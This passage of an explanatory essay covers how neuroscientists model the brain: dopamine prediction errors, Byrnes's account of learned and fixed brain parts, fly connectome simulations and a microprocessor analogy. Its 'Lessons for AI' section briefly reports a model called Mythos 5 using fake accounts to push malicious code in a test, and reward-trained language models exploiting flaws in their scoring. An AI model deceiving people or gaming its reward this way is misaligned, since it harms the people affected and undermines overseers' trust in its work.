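Supporters of prediction errors have also moved beyond the 1997 version. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) studied mice choosing between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. Errors calculated from Bayesian beliefs about the current payoffs matched dopamine release better than errors from simpler models. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues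 (2020) activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which. The rats linked the cues to what came next, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* also concludes that dopamine is critical to learning about events that involve no reward. Nobody disputes the original recordings, but they are no longer enough to show which calculation produced them.

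### Learned and fixed parts of the brain

An animal can predict rewards only if something already counts as a reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a general account of where rewards come from. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain by whether each part is useful before it has learned anything.

Byrnes estimates that over 90 per cent of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the cerebellum. At first, the signals from these regions are no more useful to the animal than random ones, like the outputs of a neural network with random weights. Most of the rest of the brain is the hypothalamus, which monitors the body's needs, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. These work from birth and contain drives and reflexes that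 evolution has largely fixed. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

According to Byrnes, the cortex is not a blank slate, because genes can still set its learning rules and large-scale wiring. The brain's fixed parts can also change. For example, one connection in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens each time the mouse wins a fight, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which changes but could never learn to do anything but count.

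### How a fixed drive could respond to a learned idea

People care about many things that evolution could not have anticipated. Someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, but no gene can specify which neurons will come to represent scientists. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, explains Byrnes's solution, which relies on circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the fixed parts of the brain. Suppose a dentist has hurt a child:

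1. The child's brainstem reacts to the pain.
2. A circuit that predicts this reaction strengthens its inputs from the cortical neurons active at the time, including those that represent the dentist.
3. A parent later mentions the dentist. The same cortical neurons become active, and the circuit predicts pain.
4. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine this with other predictions and with information from the body, such as hunger, to judge the thought of going.
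5. If the judgement is bad, the brain drops that thought and tries another, such as hiding. A thought that gets a good judgement lasts longer and can guide action.

Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these circuits. One of them would predict how good or bad a thought is overall, much like V in the dopamine formula.

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows why one such prediction might not be enough. Rats learned to avoid a lever whose appearance meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt, and the rats went straight to the lever before tasting the water in this new state. A single stored value for the lever would still have been negative, whereas a separate prediction of saltiness, combined with the body's need for salt, would make the lever attractive. But any model in which the rat remembers what the lever leads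 to would also explain this, so the result isn't evidence for Byrnes's circuits in particular.

### Evidence for and against the division

The best evidence for fixed drives comes from experiments on animals. The Asterisk essay cites one laboratory that found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus driving isolated animals to seek company, and another that found a different set involved in mating. In songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. A reward signal can therefore depend on a learned memory and on the social setting, as Byrnes's account requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain can have many teaching signals.

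A 2023 study also found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The essay takes this as a sign that evolution built many specialised circuits there. That is plausible, but these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, and those functions might explain the variety without any teaching signals.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch has less direct support. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. Many neuroscientists also think, though others disagree, that all parts of the cortex use much the same algorithm. If so, the parts probably acquire their different jobs by learning.

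Byrnes also infers from the size of the genome that the cerebellum's fine wiring is partly random, so other neurons have to learn how to use it. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. The genome holds less than a gigabyte (eight billion bits), which is under one bit for every six of these cells and too little to specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a similar structure. However, a short genetic rule could still generate a large and useful pattern.

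Byrnes is confident in the hypothesis mainly because it keeps leading to satisfying explanations of other facts. This is the weakest part of the case, because someone who can add drives and predictors as needed can adjust the explanation until it fits the facts. Bowers and Davis made a similar complaint about Bayesian models.

The division could still be wrong in ways that experiments would reveal. The clearest counterexample would be a useful behaviour that newborns perform without having learned it and that the cortex controls. Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists, who believe evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex, would expect such cases to exist. But it is difficult to establish one:

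- The behaviour has to be real. Some researchers think newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.
- The baby must not have learned it. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may take place in the womb.
- The cortex has to produce it. Researchers could test this in newborn animals by silencing the cortex and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

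The other half of Byrnes's division would be wrong if the hypothalamus or brainstem learned complex, open-ended knowledge. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, so one small group of cortical neurons with an inborn function would not refute the account. The account would be easier to test if Byrnes said in advance how many exceptions would refute it.

### A brain with nothing in charge

Bechtel (2023), in *Rethinking cognitive architecture*, argues that the brain contains several control structures that process information in different ways, and that none of them controls the others. He objects to looking for a single architecture behind all cognition. By contrast, Soar and ACT-R apply rules to symbols, and most brain-inspired networks model only the cortex.

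Some of these structures can do a lot alone. Cats without a cortex can live in the protected conditions of a laboratory and still choose between actions. After researchers disconnected kittens' spinal cords from their brains, the kittens' legs made coordinated movements on a treadmill and switched from walking to running as it sped up. Above the spinal cord, the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, hold back competing actions and release the one with the strongest support. Other neurons release chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. In leeches, serotonin promotes swimming and dopamine promotes crawling.

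One group of neurons in the hypothalamus promotes both eating and waking, so researchers can't assume that each group serves a single need. Dopamine in the striatum is thought to play a role in learning, but it also makes actions more likely immediately. If an experimenter raises dopamine and an animal starts pressing a lever more often, the animal may have learned to press it or may be more ready to act.

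Byrnes mainly asks which parts of the brain are useful before they learn, while Bechtel mainly asks how the parts share control. The findings on cats are consistent with both views. They show that the fixed parts can support much of an animal's life, but they don't show that a normal cortex starts out useless.

### Lessons for AI

Byrnes studies the brain because some future AI may work like one. Such a system would keep learning, plan with a world model and get its motives from a reward function that programmers would have to write. Nobody knows how to write one that would make the system care about people. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that today's language models are a poor guide to this problem. They owe most of their abilities to imitating human text, and Byrnes thinks imitation also helps them follow instructions sensibly. A system that learned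 mainly by pursuing rewards would lack that advantage. Interpretability might not help enough, because the system's world model could contain millions of unlabelled entries and would keep changing as people studied it.

Byrnes illustrates what language models lack by imagining an AI that, without human help, founds a company and builds it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue. Current agents have not done this, but they can do more than repeat what people have written. In the search by Castro and colleagues, for example, a language model proposed programs that predicted people's and animals' choices better than the best existing models.

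That result counts against Byrnes's view that language models can't really work things out beyond what people already know. It is less relevant to the company example, because the researchers set the problem and separate software scored each program. Imitation also doesn't always make agents behave sensibly. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code. Developers now train language models with rewards as well as imitation, and such models have learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Choosing a good reward function is therefore already a problem for language models, though Byrnes may be right that it would be worse for a system trained without imitation.

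The Asterisk essay also argues that rewards deserve more attention. Its title plays on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with huge amounts of computing power beat designs based on human insight. It says AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have explored training signals much less, and that they may have more to learn from the brain about those signals. It also accepts that Byrnes's model may have little relevance to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. Even a complete account of human drives might not show how to control a much more capable machine.

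*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, evaluates a broader range of ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces, which is close to what Byrnes and the essay propose. Others include copying features of the senses that make human perception hard to fool, training AI systems on brain recordings, simulating brains and bodies in detail, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks. Many of these projects could succeed even if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex.

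Inferring the brain's goals from behaviour alone raises another identifiability problem, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Someone who often works late may want money or praise, or may enjoy the work. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers can narrow the options by changing the rewards on offer, or by switching particular neurons in the hypothalamus on and off, as they already do in mice. They can rarely control neurons this way in people, whose social motives Byrnes most wants to understand.

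## Simulating nervous systems from their wiring diagrams

Byrnes hopes to describe the brain's learning rules and drives without tracing its individual connections. Some neuroscientists instead start by mapping which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. They then use this map, called a connectome, to build a computer simulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

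Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much a connectome can explain. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a public debate in 2012 in which Sebastian Seung argued that a complete map could reveal how the brain perceives and remembers. Anthony Movshon replied that we could know every connection and still not understand how electrical signals become thought and behaviour. At the time, the only adult animal with a complete map was a worm. Researchers now have complete maps of the fruit fly, an animal with much richer behaviour, and can switch many of its neurons on and off to test what a simulation predicts.

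### From brain slices to a table of connections

Making a connectome takes four main steps:

1. Stain the brain with heavy metals so that its cells show up under an electron microscope.
2. Cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one.
3. Use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice and to find the synapses.
4. Have people check the tracing and correct mistakes, such as two neurons that the software has joined together.

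The first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years just to check, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The result is a table with a row and a column for every neuron, and each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. More than 99 per cent of the entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons do not touch.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after about ten years of tracing cells with felt-tip pens on printed images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). The FlyWire consortium's map of a female fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and others published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls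 it the largest brain map to date, and *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts it at about 166,700 neurons. The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, contains the neurons that move its legs.

A connectome leaves out much of what determines a neuron's activity. It gives the number of synapses, but not how strongly each one acts, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily the receiving neuron fires. The fly maps also lack electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between cells. The neuroscientist Eve Marder warns that signals may therefore take many routes that the maps don't show. Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond the synapse and alter whole circuits, such as the circuits that make leeches swim or crawl. And because the map is made from a dead brain, it cannot show how the connections would have changed with experience.

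### The simplest simulation

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how well a simulation could do without most of this information. They used 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of the female brain map. Each one was a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, among the simplest models of a cell that sends spikes, or brief electrical pulses. It adds up its input, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The equations are

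dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5,

where v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is its input from other neurons, and time is in milliseconds. The second equation makes each input fade quickly. When v reaches −45, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it cannot respond again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the neurons it connects to, and it changes the input g of each one by

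w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts.

The sign depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which software can predict from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They adjusted only the constant 0.275. The other constants came from earlier studies and were the same for every neuron.

Suppose a neuron receives 100 synapses from each of two excitatory neurons. A spike from one of them raises g by 27.5 millivolts, but g fades before v can rise by the same amount, so v rises by at most 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 needed to fire. If both neurons spike together, v would rise by 8.7 millivolts, so the receiving neuron fires. If an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses onto the receiving neuron also spikes at the same moment, v rises by only 6.5 millivolts and the receiving neuron does not fire.

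In each experiment, the researchers made a chosen group of sensory neurons fire at a set rate for one second and recorded which other neurons responded. They could also silence a neuron by removing its output.

### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 helps lift it. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. Shiu and colleagues had chosen the constant to produce a strong response in MN9, so this was not a real prediction. But when they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the constant would not have been enough without the real wiring.

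In a harder test, the researchers used light to activate 106 other types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The simulation predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not activate MN9, 4 also made flies lift the proboscis. The simulation was correct for 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been correct for 87 per cent, so the 10 successes out of 11 are better evidence of its accuracy than the overall percentage.

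Shiu and colleagues could test 164 predictions in all, and 91 per cent were correct. Without the 106 types of neuron, 84 per cent were correct. An announcement of a later project, reposted by Human Progress, gives the model's accuracy as 95 per cent, which matches the result for the 106 types alone.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The simulation predicted that one group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mildly salty food. It also predicted that the inhibition would be too weak to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

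The simulation also showed why counting direct connections isn't enough. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Despite these similar counts, the simulation predicted that only the group with 103 would activate the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. In the simulation, the group with 78 synapses also excited three inhibitory neurons, which cancelled its effect. When the researchers silenced those three neurons in the model, the group did activate the grooming neuron. They had not yet tried this in a fly, but the proposed mechanism is specific enough for an experiment to refute.

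The simulation's failures were also informative. In living flies, activating a neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another neuron that normally holds the movement back. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. The simulation also got a neuron called Usnea wrong. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to make certain slow-acting chemical signals, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea works through these signals, which the simulation doesn't include.

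Changing the constant by 30 per cent in either direction, and adjusting the sensory input to compensate, lowered accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent. Treating glutamate as excitatory had a greater effect, because bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding. For these simple responses, knowing whether a connection excites or inhibits seems to matter more than knowing its exact strength.

### Using a task to fill in the missing values

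To detect motion, a fly has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, so some neurons must respond more slowly than others. This makes a model whose neurons all have identical properties a poor starting point. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, therefore used training to find the values that the wiring diagram doesn't supply.

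The researchers simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the fly's visual system, keeping the wiring fixed. All neurons of one type shared the same response speed and resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types shared the same strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million if every connection strength had been unknown. The researchers then trained these values so that a second network, the decoder, could work out how things were moving in film clips from the simulated neurons' activity. The decoder received the activity from only one instant, so the simulated neurons had to detect the motion.

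Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the simulation from different starting values, without using any recordings of neurons, and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether 32 types of neuron respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction was right for all 32. The simulations also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of motion.

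The simulation needed both the real wiring and training on the task to predict neural activity well. With the real wiring but random values instead of trained ones, it predicted most preferences for light or dark but did poorly on the direction of motion. It also predicted neural activity poorly when it was trained but had only a rough diagram of which cell types connect to which.

Even together, they did not always give a single answer. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in living flies. It did so in some of the 50 versions, responded to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The versions that preferred upward motion did slightly better at the task. In those that preferred downward motion, two of the neuron's inputs had swapped roles, with the one that should respond to light responding to dark and vice versa. Recording from the T4 neuron alone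 would rule out these versions and also show how the two inputs behave.

### When wiring does not determine activity

A connectome may not determine how a circuit behaves, which is a problem of identifiability. Suppose a neuron excites itself through 20 synapses. If each synapse returns 4 per cent of the neuron's activity, 80 per cent comes back each time, so the activity dies away and the neuron soon loses information about its input. If each returns 6 per cent, 120 per cent comes back, so the activity grows until something limits it, and the neuron can retain that information. The connectome would show 20 synapses in both cases.

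Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied larger versions of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for the real nervous system, and trained a student network with the same wiring but different cell properties to reproduce what the teacher did. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. But recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to the abstract of a talk on the work at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024). The theory can also indicate which neurons would be most useful to record.

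Lappalainen and colleagues had more success in a similar test with networks that recognised handwritten digits. When each network had only 10 per cent of the possible connections, the activity of copies trained with the same wiring correlated at 0.85 with the original's. With 80 per cent of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. The correlation stayed above 0.9 if the copies also had rough estimates of the connection strengths. These networks had no loops, which may be one reason why their wiring constrained them more. Real brains have sparse connections, which should help, but they also have many loops.

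Recordings from flies show a similar limit. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that connectome simulations predict fairly well whether a visual neuron responds more strongly to light or dark spots, but are less accurate about the size of the area it responds to. Neuron types that shared some connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares the simulations to a pointillist painting, which gives a good overall picture but is misleading about any single dot.

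### Walking flies and the digital sphinx

In 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon combined a connectome of the brain, part of the visual system and an existing model of the fly's body. Eon joined them using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a network by trial and error. The leg motor neurons are outside the brain, so something else had to convert the brain's activity into steps.

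Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the simulation of fly vision, objected that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published its method, so other researchers could not check whether the connectome made a difference. Philip Shiu, who led the feeding study and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

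Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed how serious this objection is. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body:

1. They fed signals from the virtual fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons in a random mixture.
2. The signals spread through the worm's connectome, which stayed fixed.
3. A separate network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.
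4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the decoder until the legs moved like those of real flies.

The simulation with a worm's wiring walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. A realistic walk is therefore very weak evidence that a simulation has the right wiring, because a trained decoder can compensate for the wrong wiring. The decoder in the study of fly vision could not have done this because it received input from only one instant at a time.

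Brunton and colleagues suggested that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome, but they did not test one, and a reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the connectome may have supplied a useful rhythm, and that the connectome might do worse at a task such as navigating by sight. One asked how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain. The most direct way to tell is to train models with the real wiring and with altered wiring in the same way, then compare them.

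Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made this comparison. Their controller, FlyGM, gives each neuron in the female fly's brain a list of 32 numbers and repeatedly updates all of them by

H ← f(WH, η),

where H holds the neurons' numbers and W holds the signed synapse counts, which stay fixed. Training sets f, a small network that all the neurons share, and η, a few extra values for each neuron. Training also sets a network that brings in the body's signals and another that sends commands to its muscles. The controller learned first by imitating a standard network that could already walk, and then by reinforcement learning.

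The researchers trained several other networks in the same way. In the rewired version, every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but was connected to different neurons. The table shows how many degrees the fly's orientation was off target.

| Network | Walking straight | Hardest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with signed synapse counts | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 5.9 | 11.0 |
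| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Standard network, no connectome | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| Random connections, all equal | 11.3 | 125.4 |

On the hardest turn, the error was 8.3 degrees with the real wiring and 13.6 with the rewired version. But only the real wiring had synapse counts and signs. Without them, its error was 11.0 degrees, which is the fairer figure to compare with 13.6. About half of the advantage therefore came from which neurons connect to which, and the rest from the counts and signs. When Jin and colleagues also removed the extra values for each neuron, the error with the real wiring rose to 13.2 degrees, almost as high as that of the rewired version, which still had those values.

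These results are compatible with the digital sphinx. Brunton and colleagues showed that a body can walk realistically with the wrong wiring. Jin and colleagues' rewired network is another example, since its error when walking straight was only about two degrees larger than FlyGM's. The comparison also shows that the fly's own wiring can make a trained controller more accurate, especially on difficult turns. The sphinx experiment did not test this because it included no version with a fly's wiring.

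FlyGM walks well, but this does not show that its neurons work like a fly's. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues, following earlier experiments, treated it as inhibitory. About 24 per cent of the neurons in the fly's brain use glutamate, so FlyGM probably has the wrong sign on many of its connections.

Similar doubts apply to the videos, made after the release of the male fly connectome, in which virtual flies seemed to play computer games. Mineault explains that many of the videos' makers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the connectome itself. One virtual fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

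### Connecting the brain to the right muscles

One way to avoid a decoder that does too much is to look for the behaviour in the neurons themselves. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the fly's nerve cord and activated the neurons that carry commands to it from the brain. A neuron already known to trigger walking produced the strongest rhythm in the leg motor neurons. The researchers then removed parts of the simulated network until they had a minimal circuit of three neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory, that still generated the rhythm. John Tuthill worked on both this study and the digital sphinx.

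Another way is to replace the invented links between brain and body with real ones. Mason McGill of Janelia presented a model that does this at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), his team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals.

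When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in much the same pattern as in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. These results are stronger evidence than a realistic walk, because the model matched activity inside the animal and showed a plausible response to an intervention. But the team had not yet released the model, and had also used machine learning. Testing a version with shuffled wiring would help show how much of the match depends on the connectome.

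### Mouse and human brains

Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that a mouse's brain has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's and 1,000 times as many synapses. They estimate that a human's has about 850,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and 10 million times as many synapses. Researchers have so far mapped only parts of mouse and human brains. One map of the mouse's visual cortex, published in 2025, covers more than 70,000 synapses among 1,352 neurons.

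If proofreading took as long per neuron as it did for the first fly brain, a mouse brain would need about 23,000 person-years and a human brain about 28 million. Mapping a human brain is therefore infeasible unless software can do nearly all of the proofreading. Kyllmann and Keesey expect better imaging and AI to reduce the cost, as new sequencing machines did for genomes, but they still consider the size of mammalian brains a major obstacle.

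Running a simulation as simple as Shiu and colleagues' would be easier. Theirs took about five minutes on one processor thread for each simulated second. If the time grew in proportion to the number of synapses, a simulated second would take about three and a half days for a mouse and 95 years for a human. A million threads sharing the work with no loss of efficiency could reduce the human figure to 50 minutes.

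Such a simulation would probably work less well for a mammal. Mineault notes that brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Some of what a mouse has learned may lie in the strength of its synapses, which counting synapses would miss. Adriane Otopalik of Janelia thinks this ability to change with experience is what makes a brain a brain, and finds it odd to build a model without it.

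Adding biological detail might not solve the problem. The Blue Brain Project spent years trying to simulate rodent brain tissue in great detail, and one reviewer of *The digital sphinx* cites its failure as a lesson. The reviewer adds that nobody knows in advance which properties of neurons researchers need to measure, or how precisely.

### Whether a perfect copy would be an explanation

If researchers solved all these problems and built a simulation that always did what one particular fly would do, they could use it to predict the fly's behaviour and the effect of silencing any neuron. But to pass van Bree's test of understanding, which requires saying how the fly would have behaved with different parts, they might have to run the simulation every time. People who study language models are already in this position, despite their complete access to the network.

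A perfect copy would also include everything peculiar to that fly and wouldn't show which details matter. Benjamin Cowley, who models the fly's visual system, warns that models required to reproduce a connectome exactly may miss general principles. He also finds that the more closely a model has to follow the connectome, the harder it is to train to match the animal's behaviour and recorded activity. Kyllmann and Keesey compare a connectome to the wiring diagram of a microprocessor, and call the connectome necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

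But a copy would make an explanation much easier to find, because researchers could try thousands of interventions that would be slow or impossible in an animal. Shiu and colleagues used their simulation this way to find the three inhibitory neurons that may keep one group of sensory neurons from activating the grooming neuron. Pugliese and colleagues reduced the nerve cord to a circuit small enough to follow step by step. If they are right about how the circuit works, silencing the same neurons in living flies should disrupt the rhythm of walking.

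## Several methods applied to the same system

Researchers have a working simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. To build it, a team of enthusiasts dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The simulator they wrote is accurate enough to run old video games.

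Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated this simulation as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They wanted to know whether neuroscientists' usual methods would lead to the explanation engineers already have. Engineers explain that the processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and that other parts then carry it out, for instance by adding two numbers and storing the result. These parts consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

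### What neuroscientists' methods found in the chip

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. They used an algorithm for finding types of neuron in a connectome to sort the transistors in one region of the chip. Some of the groups corresponded to real functions. One contained the transistors that store a value between ticks of the chip's clock, and two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the parts work together to carry out an instruction.

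The researchers then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were essential to two games, and 186 to only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

If disabling one of the 186 transistors stops only Donkey Kong, that does not show that the transistor is specific to that game. The chip can run any program written for it, and its transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 from one column of an addition to the next, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture appears. Disabling the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong, even though a fourth game might need the same carry,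 and the other two games might need it a minute later.

Neuroscientists often study a neuron by plotting its tuning curve, which relates its activity to some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotted how often it spiked against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed tuned to a particular brightness, but they knew that none of their five example transistors was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The curves probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

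Pairs of transistors had almost no correlation, but the combinations that occurred across 64 transistors were very different from those that independent switches would produce. A single logic gate can have both properties. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, no two of the three signals are correlated, but all three are never 1 at once, whereas three independent signals would be 1 together an eighth of the time. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs and strong ones overall in real neurons, so they can learn little from this pattern about what a circuit does.

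Brain scanners and some electrodes measure a region's average activity. When Jonas and Kording averaged the chip's activity in a similar way, they found rhythms that varied by region and looked much like a brain's, but were only by-products of the computation. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's. The test correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip was running the game Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

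Finally, the researchers used dimension reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Two of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are important to how the chip works, but finding them does not reveal what it computes between clock ticks.

### Lazebnik's radio

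Jonas and Kording were following a thought experiment by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined how biologists would try to repair his wife's old transistor radio. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that the music stops without a certain long metal object, and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead. The researchers would argue until somebody discovered the switch that determines which object a radio needs.

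These biologists could probably fix a radio with a burnt part, because they could see which part to replace. They would have little chance if several parts were out of tune, since neither the parts' appearance nor their connections would reveal the fault. Lazebnik thought engineers do better because their diagrams include quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, that let them calculate what a circuit will do. Connectomes lack many of the equivalent quantities for neurons.

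In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined neuroscientists measuring the heat that a computer's parts give off. They compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault in other machines. This would be useful, but they still wouldn't know how a computer works.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that chips and brains are "not really comparable". He added that one group's failure to understand a chip does not mean a whole field, with decades to develop specialised tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain. Jonas and Kording agree that the two systems differ greatly, but many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because its transistors are all of one type, it has no randomness, and researchers can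 record or change anything in the simulation.

Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The fish kept swimming, but some swam less vigorously and others, surprisingly, swam more often. These partial changes may be more informative than the results from the chip, where a game either started or didn't.

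The choice of tasks also made the chip harder to understand. Starting a game involves many of the chip's functions, so a failure could have many causes. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because they can rarely find a task that uses only one of the brain's functions.

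Benster would also have set the inputs of small circuits directly and read their outputs. A one-bit adder has three inputs, two binary digits and a carry, so eight trials would show everything it does. With inputs of 1, 1 and 0, for example, it outputs a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Jonas and Kording did not try this kind of stimulation, so their results do not count against it. But this method requires knowing where the adder begins and ends, and we do not know whether the brain is made of modules like this.

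### Three kinds of evidence about 36 + 59

Unlike the chip, whose designers knew how it adds, a language model adds in a way that nobody designed. In a 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the company compared different kinds of evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answers 95, but that is little evidence of its method, just as the digital sphinx's realistic walk was little evidence of its wiring.

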